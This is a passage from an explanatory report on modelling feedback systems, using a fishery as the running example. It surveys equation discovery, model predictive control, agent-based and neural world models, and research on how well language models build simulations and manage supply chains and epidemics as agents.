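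The equilibrium equation also doesn't show which variable determines the other. Kalinin describes earlier work by Joris Mooij and colleagues, who concluded that such equations lose information about interventions unless the modeller labels each one with the variable it determines. In the fishery, a catch of 125 tonnes and a stock of 500 satisfy the equation. If the authorities fix the catch at 125, the stock adjusts, and any bad year that takes it below 500 starts a collapse. If they instead fix the stock at 500 by letting boats take only the excess, the catch adjusts but still averages close to 125, and the stock recovers from bad years.

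### Equations recovered from data

Engineers usually write feedback systems as state-space models. The state is everything about the present that matters for the future, and the input is what the agent controls. One equation calculates the next state from the current state and input. A second describes what the sensors measure, which may be only part of the state, as in the water tank. Estimating these equations from recorded data is called *system identification*.

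One recent method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), can also find the form of the equations. It relies on most systems having only a few active terms, as *SINDy with Control* (Fasel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) explains. The user first lists candidate terms, such as F, F², F³, H and F·H. The algorithm then fits the yearly change in fish as a weighted sum of these terms. It deletes every term whose weight is below a cutoff and refits the rest, repeating both steps until there are no more terms to delete. With perfect data on the fishery, it should be left with 0.5F − 0.0005F² − H.

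The cutoff is easy to get wrong because a term's weight depends on the units. Fasel and colleagues use 0.1 in their example. With fish measured in tonnes, the F² term has a weight of 0.0005, so that cutoff would delete it and, with it, the balancing loop. Measuring fish in thousands of tonnes raises the weight to 0.5, and the term is kept.

Noise and missing variables cause more trouble. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) tests SINDy on a simulated chemical reaction that oscillates. SINDy recovered the equations from complete, clean data, but failed when the researchers added 5% noise, hid one of the three variables, or left the nonlinear terms off the list of candidates. Noise does so much damage because SINDy works with changes, which are small differences between large measurements. If fish counts are off by 5%, or 30 tonnes in 600, the error in the yearly change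 is typically about 42 tonnes, while the early decline is 5 tonnes a year.

The range of the data matters as much as its quality. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that records that are too short, or that start from too few conditions, can lead to the wrong equations. Suppose all the fishery's records come from years when the stock was close to 600 tonnes and the catch close to 120 tonnes. Over that range, growth rises by about 0.1 tonnes for each tonne the stock falls, so a straight line fits it almost perfectly. An agent that extends the line to a catch of 130 tonnes predicts that the stock will settle at 500 tonnes. The forecast stays within 8 tonnes of the real stock for ten years, but the real stock drops below 500 tonnes in about year 15 and keeps falling.

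### Planning with a model

Once an agent has a model of this kind, it can choose actions by *model predictive control*. At each step it uses the model to search for the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. The method can handle delays, and it can handle hard limits because the search can reject any plan that breaks one.

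Fasel and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated epidemic with four groups of people: susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and removed. They varied the transmission rate at random for 100 days and used SINDy to recover the equations. The controller then adjusted the transmission rate once a week, looking 14 days ahead. It cut the peak share of infectious people from 11.5% to 7.5%, and to below 5% when they set that as a limit. The forecasts of a linear model fitted for comparison diverged after 150 days, but a controller using that model also stayed under the limit, though it did worse on the objective being minimised. Frequent replanning can make up for much of a model's error. However, the test was easy for SINDy because the code gave it exact, noise-free rates of change.

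Replanning doesn't correct a horizon that is too short. Suppose an agent with a perfect model of the fishery chooses a catch of 120 or 130 tonnes each year to maximise the total catch over the next ten years. Starting from 500 tonnes, it chooses 130, since the fish will last well beyond ten years, and it makes the same choice every year after that. The plan it makes in year 20 is the first to show a shortage. By then the lake holds 353 tonnes, and even a catch of 120 a year will empty it. The designer could have prevented this by requiring every ten-year plan to end with at least 500 tonnes in the lake.

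### Agent-based models

All the models so far treat the catch as a single number that somebody sets. An agent-based model instead represents the people who fish. The modeller specifies the types of actor, what each can observe, the rules they follow and the environment they share. The computer then simulates them together, and the total catch results from their interaction.

Suppose 100 boats each take 1.2 tonnes of fish a year from a lake. One skipper works out that taking 1.3 tonnes would pay better and remove only an extra 0.1 tonnes from the lake's 600. If the others copy the idea, the total catch reaches 130 tonnes a year and the fish eventually disappear. No skipper intends this outcome, which is emergent in the sense used earlier. A stock-and-flow modeller could add a rising catch by hand, but would first have to suspect that it might rise.

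Modellers base the rules on interviews, observation and theory, then adjust them until the simulated totals resemble the records. To choose a policy, an agent runs the simulation many times under each option, such as a quota for the whole lake or a limit per boat, and compares the range of results. But different rules can produce the same totals. Sixty boats that take 2 tonnes each catch 120 tonnes, the same as the fleet of 100, so records of the total catch can't show which fleet is on the lake. Yet a limit of 1.3 tonnes per boat would cut the catch of the fleet of 60 to 78 tonnes and change nothing for the fleet of 100.

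Checking many combinations of rules takes a lot of computing. Breitwieser (2025), in a doctoral thesis on large-scale simulation, notes that slow software limits how many parameter values researchers can try and how well they can test a result's sensitivity to them. His platform has run 500 billion agents at once, 84 times the previous record, and can complete a step with 800 million agents in 0.6 seconds. Software this fast shortens the checking, but modellers still need evidence about how real skippers behave.

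### Neural world models

The fifth approach trains a neural network on records of states and actions to predict the next state. An agent can then plan by feeding the network's predictions back into it for many steps, which is called a *rollout*. Such a model is only partly explicit, since people can run it separately from the agent but can't easily read it. Nobody has to choose the form of the equations, but the model usually needs more data. In *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017), controllers based on SINDy outperformed those based on neural networks, especially when data were noisy and limited.

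When data is scarce, some engineers train the network on a simulation. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, describe a digital twin (a model kept up to date by live sensors) of a port structure. Engineers simulated the structure's physics in detail under various loads and trained a network on the results. The network can predict the structure's behaviour in real time, which the original simulation is too slow to do. But the network can only reproduce what the simulation contained, including any mistakes.

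Rollouts are risky because each prediction builds on the errors in the previous one. How fast the errors grow depends on the system as well as the network. In the fishery, an error in the stock is multiplied each year by about 1.5 − F/1000, where F is the stock in tonnes. Near 600 tonnes the factor is 0.9, so old errors shrink, and a network that adds a one-tonne error each year stays within about 10 tonnes of the true stock. Near 400 tonnes the factor is 1.1, and the same network is off by 57 tonnes after 20 years. Old errors grow once the stock falls below 500 tonnes, which is where the reinforcing loop takes over. Long rollouts are therefore least reliable where a reinforcing loop dominates, which is also where a collapse happens.

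A small error can reverse a decision. Suppose a network overestimates growth by 6 tonnes a year. Its forecasts for the next year are off by only about 1%, which is excellent by the usual test of one-step accuracy. But it puts peak growth at 131 tonnes instead of 125, so it predicts that a catch of 130 will leave the lake stable at 545 tonnes. Planning adds to the problem, because an agent that searches for the best-looking plan tends to pick plans that look good only because of the model's errors.

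One response is to judge models by their long rollouts. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) does this for SINDy, choosing the list of candidate terms partly by how well the model predicts when it runs on its own output. The same test works for a neural network if the records contain long enough histories. Designers can also keep rollouts short and measure the real state often, or train several networks and distrust any plan on which they disagree. None of these methods makes a network trained on a healthy lake reliable below 400 tonnes, where it has no data and all the networks may make the same error.

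### The boundary problem

| Technique | What it needs | What it shows | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Knowledge of what affects what | Which loops exist | It is the same for a safe catch and a fatal one |
| Stock-and-flow simulation | An equation and numbers for each flow | The path that follows from each action | Small errors in the numbers reverse the result |
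| Causal graph | A graph, and records in which the action varies for outside reasons | The effect of an intervention | Feedback distorts the estimates; cyclic versions may have no solution or several |
| State-space model fitted to data | Clean records of the whole state over a wide range | Equations that a controller can plan with | The equations hold only where there were data |
| Agent-based model | Rules for each kind of actor, and computing time | How the total arises from individual choices | Different rules fit the same records |
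| Neural world model | Large amounts of data | The next state, without anyone choosing equations | Errors compound over long rollouts |

All these techniques are limited by what somebody chooses to include. The modeller chooses the variables in a diagram or causal graph, and the designers of a neural network choose which measurements to record. *AutoSINDy* (2026) notes that users of most versions of SINDy still choose the candidate terms themselves. Adler observes that agent-based models may also have a fixed set of actors, strategies and rules, even when the actors adapt. Language models can now help to draft all of these models, which changes who makes these choices, but the choices still have to be made.

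A model misses the effects of any loop outside its boundary, however well the modeller has fitted everything inside it. Every version of the fishery with a fixed catch of 120 tonnes a year has a stable level at 600 tonnes. But scarce fish fetch higher prices, and higher prices attract more boats. If each tonne lost from the stock raises the yearly catch by more than 0.1 tonnes, the level of 600 is no longer stable. Suppose the figure is 0.15 and a bad year leaves 590 tonnes. The catch rises to 121.5 tonnes while growth is only 120.95, so the stock keeps falling, by 0.55 tonnes that year. A model without the price loop forecasts a gain of 0.95 tonnes. The difference of 1.5 tonnes is far too small to notice in fish counts that are off by 30 tonnes.

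## Can language models build these models themselves?

A model of the fishery includes the price loop only if somebody thinks of it. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about fisheries and markets, so they might suggest a loop that a specialist would miss, and they can write equations in seconds. The best language models now turn a clear description into a working simulation most of the time. They are less reliable at supplying mechanisms that the description leaves out, and many of their mistakes produce simulations that run normally but give wrong results.

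### Turning text into diagrams

The System Dynamics Bot, an early attempt, used a language model to draw causal loop diagrams from text. *From Text to Map* (Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) compared its output with 20 published diagrams and with diagrams that three modellers had drawn from 30 people's written answers. The bot found about 60% of the links and feedback loops in each set.

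A score like that mixes two skills, reading the text and knowing the subject. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) tests them separately. The benchmark is built on sd-ai, an open-source platform that connects language models to modelling software. In its translation tests, a program invents nouns and writes simple causal sentences about them. For example, if more blorps cause more trenkles, and more trenkles cause fewer blorps, the correct diagram has one plus arrow and one minus arrow, which form a balancing loop. Because the nouns are invented, no language model can have learned the answer from a textbook. In similar tests, the language model must add links to a partly finished diagram without changing the existing ones.

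The causal reasoning tests concern real subjects, such as a pandemic or change in an organisation. The language model reads a short background text and draws a diagram, which must contain every variable and link that experts consider essential. The diagram can include extra content, but the model fails the test if even one essential link is missing or has the wrong sign.

Metcalf and Schoenberg tested seven Claude and Gemini models from 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven.

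| Task | Diagrams | Stock-and-flow models | Discussion of a given model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating stated causes | 83–100% | 78–89% | |
| Adding to an existing model | 63–100% | 44–89% | |
| Including the mechanisms experts require | 0–33% | 33–67% | |
| Following instructions | 67–89% | 33–67% | |
| Repairing errors | | 0–43% | |
| Pointing out errors | | | 71–100% |
| Explaining a model's behaviour | | | 50–83% |
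| Listing the steps to build a model | | | 50–100% |
| All tests | 72–89% | 52–63% | 65–94% |

Six of the seven language models scored between 88% and 100% at translating stated causes into diagrams, but none passed more than one of the three diagram tests on the mechanisms experts require. There are also only three such tests for stock-and-flow models, and a language model that passes one of three tests could have a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. Still, all seven did badly on the diagram tests, passing 4 of 21 attempts between them, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. This weakness is hard to see in the overall diagram scores because 24 of the 53 tests are translation.

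Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) give an example of the same weakness in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three textbook stories, each built around a well-known loop pattern. One was about growth that runs into a limit. GPT-4o often labelled it "Growth and Underinvestment", a pattern with a similar rise and fall, but where the limit comes from failing to invest in time. That label would point a manager to the wrong remedy. Botello and colleagues call this error a structural hallucination, in which the model chooses a plausible structure because of a surface resemblance. GPT-4o identified the pattern correctly once the prompt defined the patterns.

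Organisations with confidential data may want to run a language model on their own computers. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same 53 diagram tests on such local models and on cloud services. The best cloud model scored 89% and the best local one 77%. The gap was widest when the task was to update an existing diagram, where two cloud models passed all eight tests and the best local model overall passed one. The local models dropped old links and invented new ones to close loops that the text only hinted at. (Leitch used a single random seed, so small differences between models mean little.)

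An invented loop can do as much harm as a missing one. Suppose a language model adds a balancing loop to the fishery model, in which boats stay in harbour when fish are scarce. If skippers don't behave that way, an agent using the fishery model will expect a shrinking stock to recover without an imposed cut in the catch.

### Writing models that run

Stock-and-flow models are harder to build because they also need equations. The best overall BEAMS score for them is 63%, and no language model repaired more than 43% of the faulty models. The same language models were good at finding the errors when discussing the faulty models. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the errors in all seven but repaired none of them. Metcalf and Schoenberg partly blame the language models' tendency to expand a model when asked to fix it, and suggest passing the written diagnosis to the tool that edits the model.

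Claude Opus 4.6 had the best discussion score, 94%, but this is less impressive than it looks. For questions about why a model behaves as it does, the input already includes an analysis of which loops dominate and when, so the language model only has to restate that analysis correctly.

Computer systems offer a different test, because the program code specifies the system's behaviour completely. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to write formal models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a specification language with software that can explore the states a model can reach. The researchers then compared these formal models with logs of the real programs. One of the simplest systems was a spinlock, which makes one part of a program wait while another uses a shared resource. Every language model produced a spinlock model that matched at least 80% of the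 logged actions.

The language models did far worse on Etcd Raft, about 2,000 lines of code that keep several servers in agreement when some fail. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model that ran well enough to compare with the logs, and that model matched 8% of the actions. Translating the code statement by statement raised this to 15%.

Cheng and colleagues also checked the AI-written models against two kinds of requirement. A safety property rules out something bad, such as two parts of a program holding the same lock at once. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the release of the lock. The models violated 8% of the safety properties and 42% of the liveness properties. Modeling a feedback loop also raises liveness questions, such as whether a stock ever settles.

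The language models in these tests are no longer the strongest, and newer ones have done much better on related tasks, though Metcalf and Schoenberg presented the same BEAMS scores again in July 2026. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 written specifications of manufacturing systems, ranging from a single machine to real production lines. It built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. A valid simulation had to come within 5% of a reference model on output and machine use, and within 15% on queues and waiting times. The two researchers needed 12 to 14.5 minutes each to build two of the models by hand. In 2025, a panel of experts had estimated that the ability to build a simulation and answer questions with it was one to two decades away.

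The specifications describe how the machines connect, so this resembles the translation tests more than the causal reasoning tests. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) comes closer to testing causal reasoning, the harder task. In it, 16 language models received descriptions of physical devices with noisy measurements, and had to assemble models of the devices from a standard library of components. One description, of a mass on a spring, left out the damper that makes the oscillations die away, so the language models had to infer it from the data. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol solved all four simulated tasks in every repetition, but seven of the 16 language models never matched the data to within the noise on any task.

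The best language models can recover a missing mechanism when the physics is well understood and good measurements exist. Models of organisations and markets usually have neither, so the low BEAMS scores on expert mechanisms may be harder to improve there.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also replace the equations by serving as a neural world model, with states and actions described in words. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five environments, including simulated household chores and an online shop.

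In the household environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact next state 65% of the time, and 77% after seeing three examples. A much smaller model reached 99.9% after further training on 40,000 recorded runs. In the shop, Claude got 59% without examples and 57% with them, and the small model got 79% after training on 70,000 runs. The possible search results are too varied for the small model to learn them all.

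*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that language models without such training have particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen in the environment on their own. Modeling a fishery involves both, because the tonnes of fish have to add up and the fish breed regardless of what the boats do.

Li, Wang and colleagues also let agents act inside the small model's simulations and then replayed their actions in the real environments. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment. In the shop, they succeeded 67% as often. Starting the shop simulation from real search results raised one agent's relative success rate from 56% to nearly 100%, so occasional data from the real system can correct much of the drift.

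A simulator trained on one agent's behaviour can also make wrong predictions about an agent that behaves differently. In an environment of simulated science experiments, a simulator trained only on runs by GPT-4o did badly with a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as its real ones. Training on runs by four different agents raised this to 81%. The equations fitted to fishery records near 600 tonnes had the same limitation.

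A nearly perfect prediction can still omit a detail that the agent's decision depends on. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a simulated shop page that looks almost identical to the real one but lacks the product the agent was sent to buy. The paper proposes judging simulators by whether the agent makes the same decision in them as in the real environment. This test would also have flagged the fishery forecast that was off by 1% and made a fatal catch look safe.

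### Should AI have to show its model?

Metcalf and Schoenberg argue that AI can be used responsibly on society's problems only if it explicitly builds simulation models, because modellers have established methods for finding out why a simulation behaves as it does and can use them to understand why an AI tool recommends one option over another. When a language model acts as the simulator, modellers have nothing comparable to inspect. Schoenberg works for isee systems, which sells system dynamics software.

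The argument assumes that the advice comes from the simulation. A language model could write a good simulation and then give the advice it would have given without one, so somebody has to run the simulation and check that the recommendation follows from it.

A more serious objection is that people may trust a fluent but wrong model too much. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's manufacturing tests, the faulty models built and ran but gave wrong answers. Dropping the automatic check that a model builds and runs made no detectable difference to the success rate. Only comparison with reference models exposed all the errors.

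Frochte and Schmidt describe a more troubling case, in which a model also agreed with the measurements. It represented an electric motor, where current produces torque, torque speeds the motor up, and a faster motor generates a voltage that opposes the current. This is a balancing loop, and for this type of motor the laws of physics require the same constant in the torque and voltage equations. The AI agent fitted the two constants separately and got 1.158 for torque and 0.614 for voltage. Its model still matched every measurement almost to within the sensor noise, and passed five further experiments that the agent had not seen, because errors in the model's values for the battery cancelled out the mistake. But the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. More measurements of the same kind could not have revealed the mistake.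 The agent mentioned the two constants in its report and said that the data required them.

Some failures were easier to catch. In 39 of the 58 failed runs by the nine better language models, the agent delivered a model that didn't fit its own data closely enough, and about half of the reports from those runs mentioned the poor fit. Results improved in a follow-up experiment in which the agents were told how close the fit had to be.

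These experiments show that running without errors and fitting the data well are weak grounds for trusting a model. They don't show how often misplaced trust would lead to a bad decision, because they tested the models and not the people who would rely on them. The experiments support part of Metcalf and Schoenberg's case, because Frochte and Schmidt could find the error in the motor model only because the model was explicit, which let them compare energy in with energy out.

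Metcalf and Schoenberg want AI to complement human modellers, who would challenge its assumptions. Human modellers make mistakes too, and AI can help find them. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent rebuild a published simulation of a robotic welding workshop in two software tools. Comparing the agent's models with the experts' original exposed an error in the original. The agent's models agreed with the corrected original to within 1%.

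A language model can also review a diagram before anyone turns it into equations. In *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, researchers asked a language model to diagram the same system many times and counted how often each link appeared. They compared the results with an expert diagram of the risk of power cuts, and turned the variables the model had added into grouped suggestions for the experts. A fishery modeller could find a missing price loop this way.

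Agreement among AI-built models is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems. In Frochte and Schmidt's failed runs, language models from different families repeatedly produced the same wrong parameter values. A conservation law or an independently built reference model is a better check than another language model's answer.

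## How well do AI agents control systems with delayed feedback?

A language model that can write a simulation of a warehouse may not manage the warehouse well. Many firms will skip the simulation and ask a language-model agent every day or week how much to order. In experiments, recent language models usually do this better than people but worse than a simple rule that accounts for what is already on order. Some also make very different decisions when researchers repeat the same test.

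### How people play the beer game

The usual test is the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what the next company down the chain ordered and decides how much to order from the next company up (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A unit in stock costs 0.5 a week and a unit owed to a customer costs 1. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

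Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper for a well-known article of 1989, studied how people play. Their orders swung widely, and the swings grew from the retailer up to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Most players blamed outside events, although the swings came from their own decisions. Sterman found that a simple rule explains their orders well:

order = expected demand + α·(S′ − S − β·L)

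Here S is the stock on hand minus unfilled orders, L is the supply line and S′ is a target. The player orders a fraction α of the shortfall each week and counts a fraction β of the supply line. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing.

The average player had an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34. Suppose such a player is 10 units short and has already ordered 10 extra units. The player needs nothing more, but counts only 3.4 of the units on order, so orders another 1.7 this week. The player keeps over-ordering until the delivery arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come.

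Uncertainty about demand doesn't explain the mistake. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the other usual business causes, such as price changes and rationing, but the bullwhip effect remained. However, players improved significantly with repeated practice in two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez.

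People have trouble with accumulation even when there are no delays or feedback loops. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. All had taken calculus. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). But only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and only 31% could say when the fewest were.

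The store is fullest when the two lines on the graph cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. Almost a third of the students instead chose the minute when the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock must rise and fall in step with its flows. Simpler graphs, familiar settings and incentives didn't eliminate the error. The same assumption leads people to expect that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air will fall as soon as emissions do, although it keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what nature removes.

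### Language models in the same position

Language models learn from text by people who make these mistakes and from textbooks that explain them, so we can't tell in advance whether the models will make them too. A pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* (2026), put people and ChatGPT agents in charge of a production line with two stocks. Once a day for 25 days, they set how much work entered the line, aiming to keep its output at a target rate. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a rule based on Little's law.

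Under Little's law, the average number of items in a process equals the rate of output times the average time each item spends there. If the target is 10 items a day and each takes 6 days, the process should hold 60 items. Sterman's rule contains the same idea, since a player needs a supply line equal to weekly demand times the delivery time in weeks. Anyone who knows the rate and the time can calculate how much to have in progress and avoid exceeding it.

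Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four beer game players with language-model agents. In each test, four copies of one model ran the supply chain for 25 weeks, and each copy saw only its own company's position. The researchers repeated every test 30 times with the same instructions and customer demand. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, from 12 classes, who had played under the same conditions.

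| Model in all four roles | Mean cost of a game | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Given only the basic instructions, GPT-5 mini had an average cost 33% below that of the student teams. The best model, Qwen-3 4B, has only 4 billion parameters, and its average cost was 77% below the students'. A better prompt, shared information about demand and a cap on spending raised the saving to 80%. Older models did much worse, and some, such as GPT-4o mini, incurred roughly twice the students' costs. Two others, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

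The averages hide a lot of risk. The reported savings imply that an average student team paid between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst game cost far more than a typical student game. A firm runs its supply chain only once, so it would care about the worst case as much as the average.

### The agent bullwhip

The usual bullwhip effect describes how much a company's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues also measured how much the order for a given week varied across the 30 games. Customer demand was the same in every game, so a consistent agent would have ordered about the same amount in that week of every game.

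Suppose that in week 15 of four games, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variance between games is 0.5 for the retailer and 8 for the wholesaler, a sixteenfold increase in one step up the supply chain. Long and colleagues call this growth the *agent bullwhip*. In their games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between games, but the distributor's and the factory's differed greatly. The differences also grew over time within each company, because a slightly larger order in week 3, for example, changes the stock, backlog and deliveries on which the agent bases its later orders.

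The tank from the start of the report behaves the same way. If an agent always orders the whole gap, two tanks whose gaps differ by one unit at the start are seven units apart by week 14. Such an agent would turn any small difference into an agent bullwhip, even if it made no random choices.

A company's orders vary partly because customer demand changes and partly because of the agents' own decisions. To isolate the effect of the agents' decisions, Long and colleagues ran the game with customers who bought 4 units every week. Orders still differed between games, and the differences still grew further up the chain and later in the game. Firms usually try to reduce the bullwhip effect by smoothing demand or sharing information about it, but these methods can't remove variation that the agents themselves create.

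Language models choose their words partly at random. To reduce the effect of this randomness, Long and colleagues sampled every order 10 times, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer. Neither sample size made the games noticeably more alike, and extreme orders remained. They conclude that the problem lies more in how the agents decide than in random noise. An agent that overreacts to a backlog or forgets what is on its way will usually do so in most of the 100 samples. The supply chain also amplifies any randomness left after this voting, so voting has to remove almost all of it to make the games more alike.

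Having copies of a model discuss each order isn't a reliable fix either. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of organising a language-model agent in a beer game where the agent ran only the retailer and fixed equations ran the other companies. Cooperative discussion gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

### The same game, calm or chaotic

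Results can vary so much between runs that comparisons between models become meaningless. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models run a similar chain of four companies for 12 periods. She measured amplification as the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. In some games, a fire stopped production for three periods at the supplier, the company at the top of the chain.

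Amar then repeated some games with the same model, prompt and customer demand. In one game with a fire, run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's amplification was 8 the first time and 134 the second. In another, it fell from 94 to 28. In the first set of games, a fire hardly affected how much the factory's orders varied. Someone who saw only the second set would conclude that a fire makes those orders about six times as variable.

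Three demand sequences per condition are too few to show much about how any one model copes with a fire, but some findings did hold up. All three models that Amar tested amplified demand, by a factor of 7 to 25 for the retailer and 13 to 179 for the supplier. Two of the models often ordered in bursts. A typical retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0, although customers bought about 12 units every period and placing an order cost nothing extra. In their explanations, the agents mentioned goods that were on the way, so they seem to have noticed the supply line but still didn't order smoothly.

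Some of the apparent bad decisions were caused by failed requests. In the first set of games, 22 of the 288 requests to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and Amar's software recorded each failure as an order of zero. The company then ran short and ordered more later, which looked like poor judgement by the agent. Anyone using such an agent in a real supply chain would need to decide what happens when it doesn't answer.

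### Spending caps and training

Long and colleagues found two remedies that work better than voting. The simpler one is to give each agent a budget, set in their later tests at twice total customer demand, and block orders that exceed it. This limits how much an agent can over-order when it runs out of stock, which protects every company further up the chain. The cap lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

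For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues report a saving of 3% in one part of the paper and 22% in another. With the larger figure, they report that the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the mean and that the cost of the most expensive game fell by 45%. Whichever figure is right, the cap probably helps more in rare, very expensive games than in ordinary ones.

The researchers could choose a good cap because they knew how much customers would buy, but a firm has to guess. A cap that is too high won't stop a panic, and one that is too low will stop the agent from responding when demand really does rise. The cap also doesn't improve the agent's ordering rule, so an agent with a poor rule will keep following it up to the limit.

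The other remedy is to train the model on the game itself. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play several games at a time with random customer demand. They judged each order by the costs from that week to the end of the game, and compared it with the same company's orders in the same week of the other games. Training then shifted the model toward the better orders. The method suits delayed feedback because it takes into account costs that appear many weeks after an order.

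Training cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the mean, and no company ever ordered 100 units or more in a week. The model had trained on random demand, not the standard pattern used in the test, so it hadn't simply memorised the right orders. The improvement is also the best evidence that randomness in language models doesn't make the instability unavoidable.

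These gains came from training one model on the experience of all four companies and using a copy of it in each. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each company on its own experience and costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attributed this to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. But their most successful shared model had also learned from each company's own costs, so pooling the experience may have mattered more, because it exposed one model to both the buyer's and the supplier's side of every order. Real firms would find pooling hardly easier to arrange than sharing cost information, because suppliers and customers would have to share their records.

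### Does it help to explain the loops?

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, tried explaining the system to an agent instead of training it. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, played the mayor of a city of one million people. Every week for most of a year, it saw the latest number of cases and some of its own past decisions, then chose how far to shut down businesses, from 0% to 100%. The researchers instructed it to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions.

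In the simulation, an infected person at first infects two others on average, and a complete shutdown cuts transmission by 80%. Stopping the early growth takes a shutdown of about 63%. Infected people take four days to become infectious, so a decision affects the case numbers only after a delay.

Some of the mayors also received a paragraph about feedback, which explained in plain language that infections lead to more infections, that the epidemic slows as people become immune, and that restrictions reduce the spread at an economic cost. The researchers also tested a group of ten agents, with and without the paragraph, and averaged their decisions.

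They ran all of this in two worlds. In the first, people ignored the disease unless the mayor imposed restrictions. In the second, people also became more careful on their own as cases rose, and relaxed as cases fell. At 2,000 reported cases a day, for example, their caution alone halved transmission. The second world is harder to manage because the public's caution disappears just as restrictions start to work. The paragraph for that world also described this extra loop.

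| Mayor | Cases over the year, first world | Cases over the year, second world |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Baseline | Baseline |
| One agent with the paragraph | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten agents | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Average of ten agents with the paragraph | About half as many | About a third fewer |

The paragraph made the mayors act earlier and forecast cases more accurately. Without it, they mostly reacted to last week's numbers and stayed close to their previous decision, and averaging ten of them made matters worse. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest two explanations. The more likely one seems to be that averaging makes a policy slower to change. The other is that a single bad decision, such as lifting all restrictions, can spoil the average, but one such vote among ten lowers an average of 60% only to 54%. Averaging can't correct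 an error that all ten agents share, such as acting late, just as voting couldn't correct the beer game agents. With the paragraph, the shared error was smaller, and averaging could help by removing random mistakes.

The study measured success by the number of cases, although the mayor's task included protecting the economy. In the first world, the informed mayors imposed stronger restrictions, so they may simply have read the paragraph as a hint to be stricter. The second world gives better evidence that they understood something, because average transmission there was about the same for all four kinds of mayor, and the informed ones seem to have done better by acting sooner. The paragraph was entirely correct, which a real mayor can't expect of expert advice, and the mayor received accurate case numbers every week.

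Giving agents more data does not always improve their decisions. In the beer game, Long and colleagues gave some agents extra information from a coordinator that could see the whole chain. Telling every company what customers had bought that week lowered costs for all the models, by between 7% and 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's demand alone. Information about goods in the pipeline, which human players neglect, helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

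One possible reason is that an agent also needs to know how to use the numbers it is given. If it reads "40 units on the way", it must know to subtract them from its next order. The mayor's paragraph explained how the parts of the system affect each other, while the coordinator only reported their current values. Nobody has compared the two kinds of help in the same experiment, so the difference could also come from the models or the tasks.

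### Acting step by step or searching a simulation

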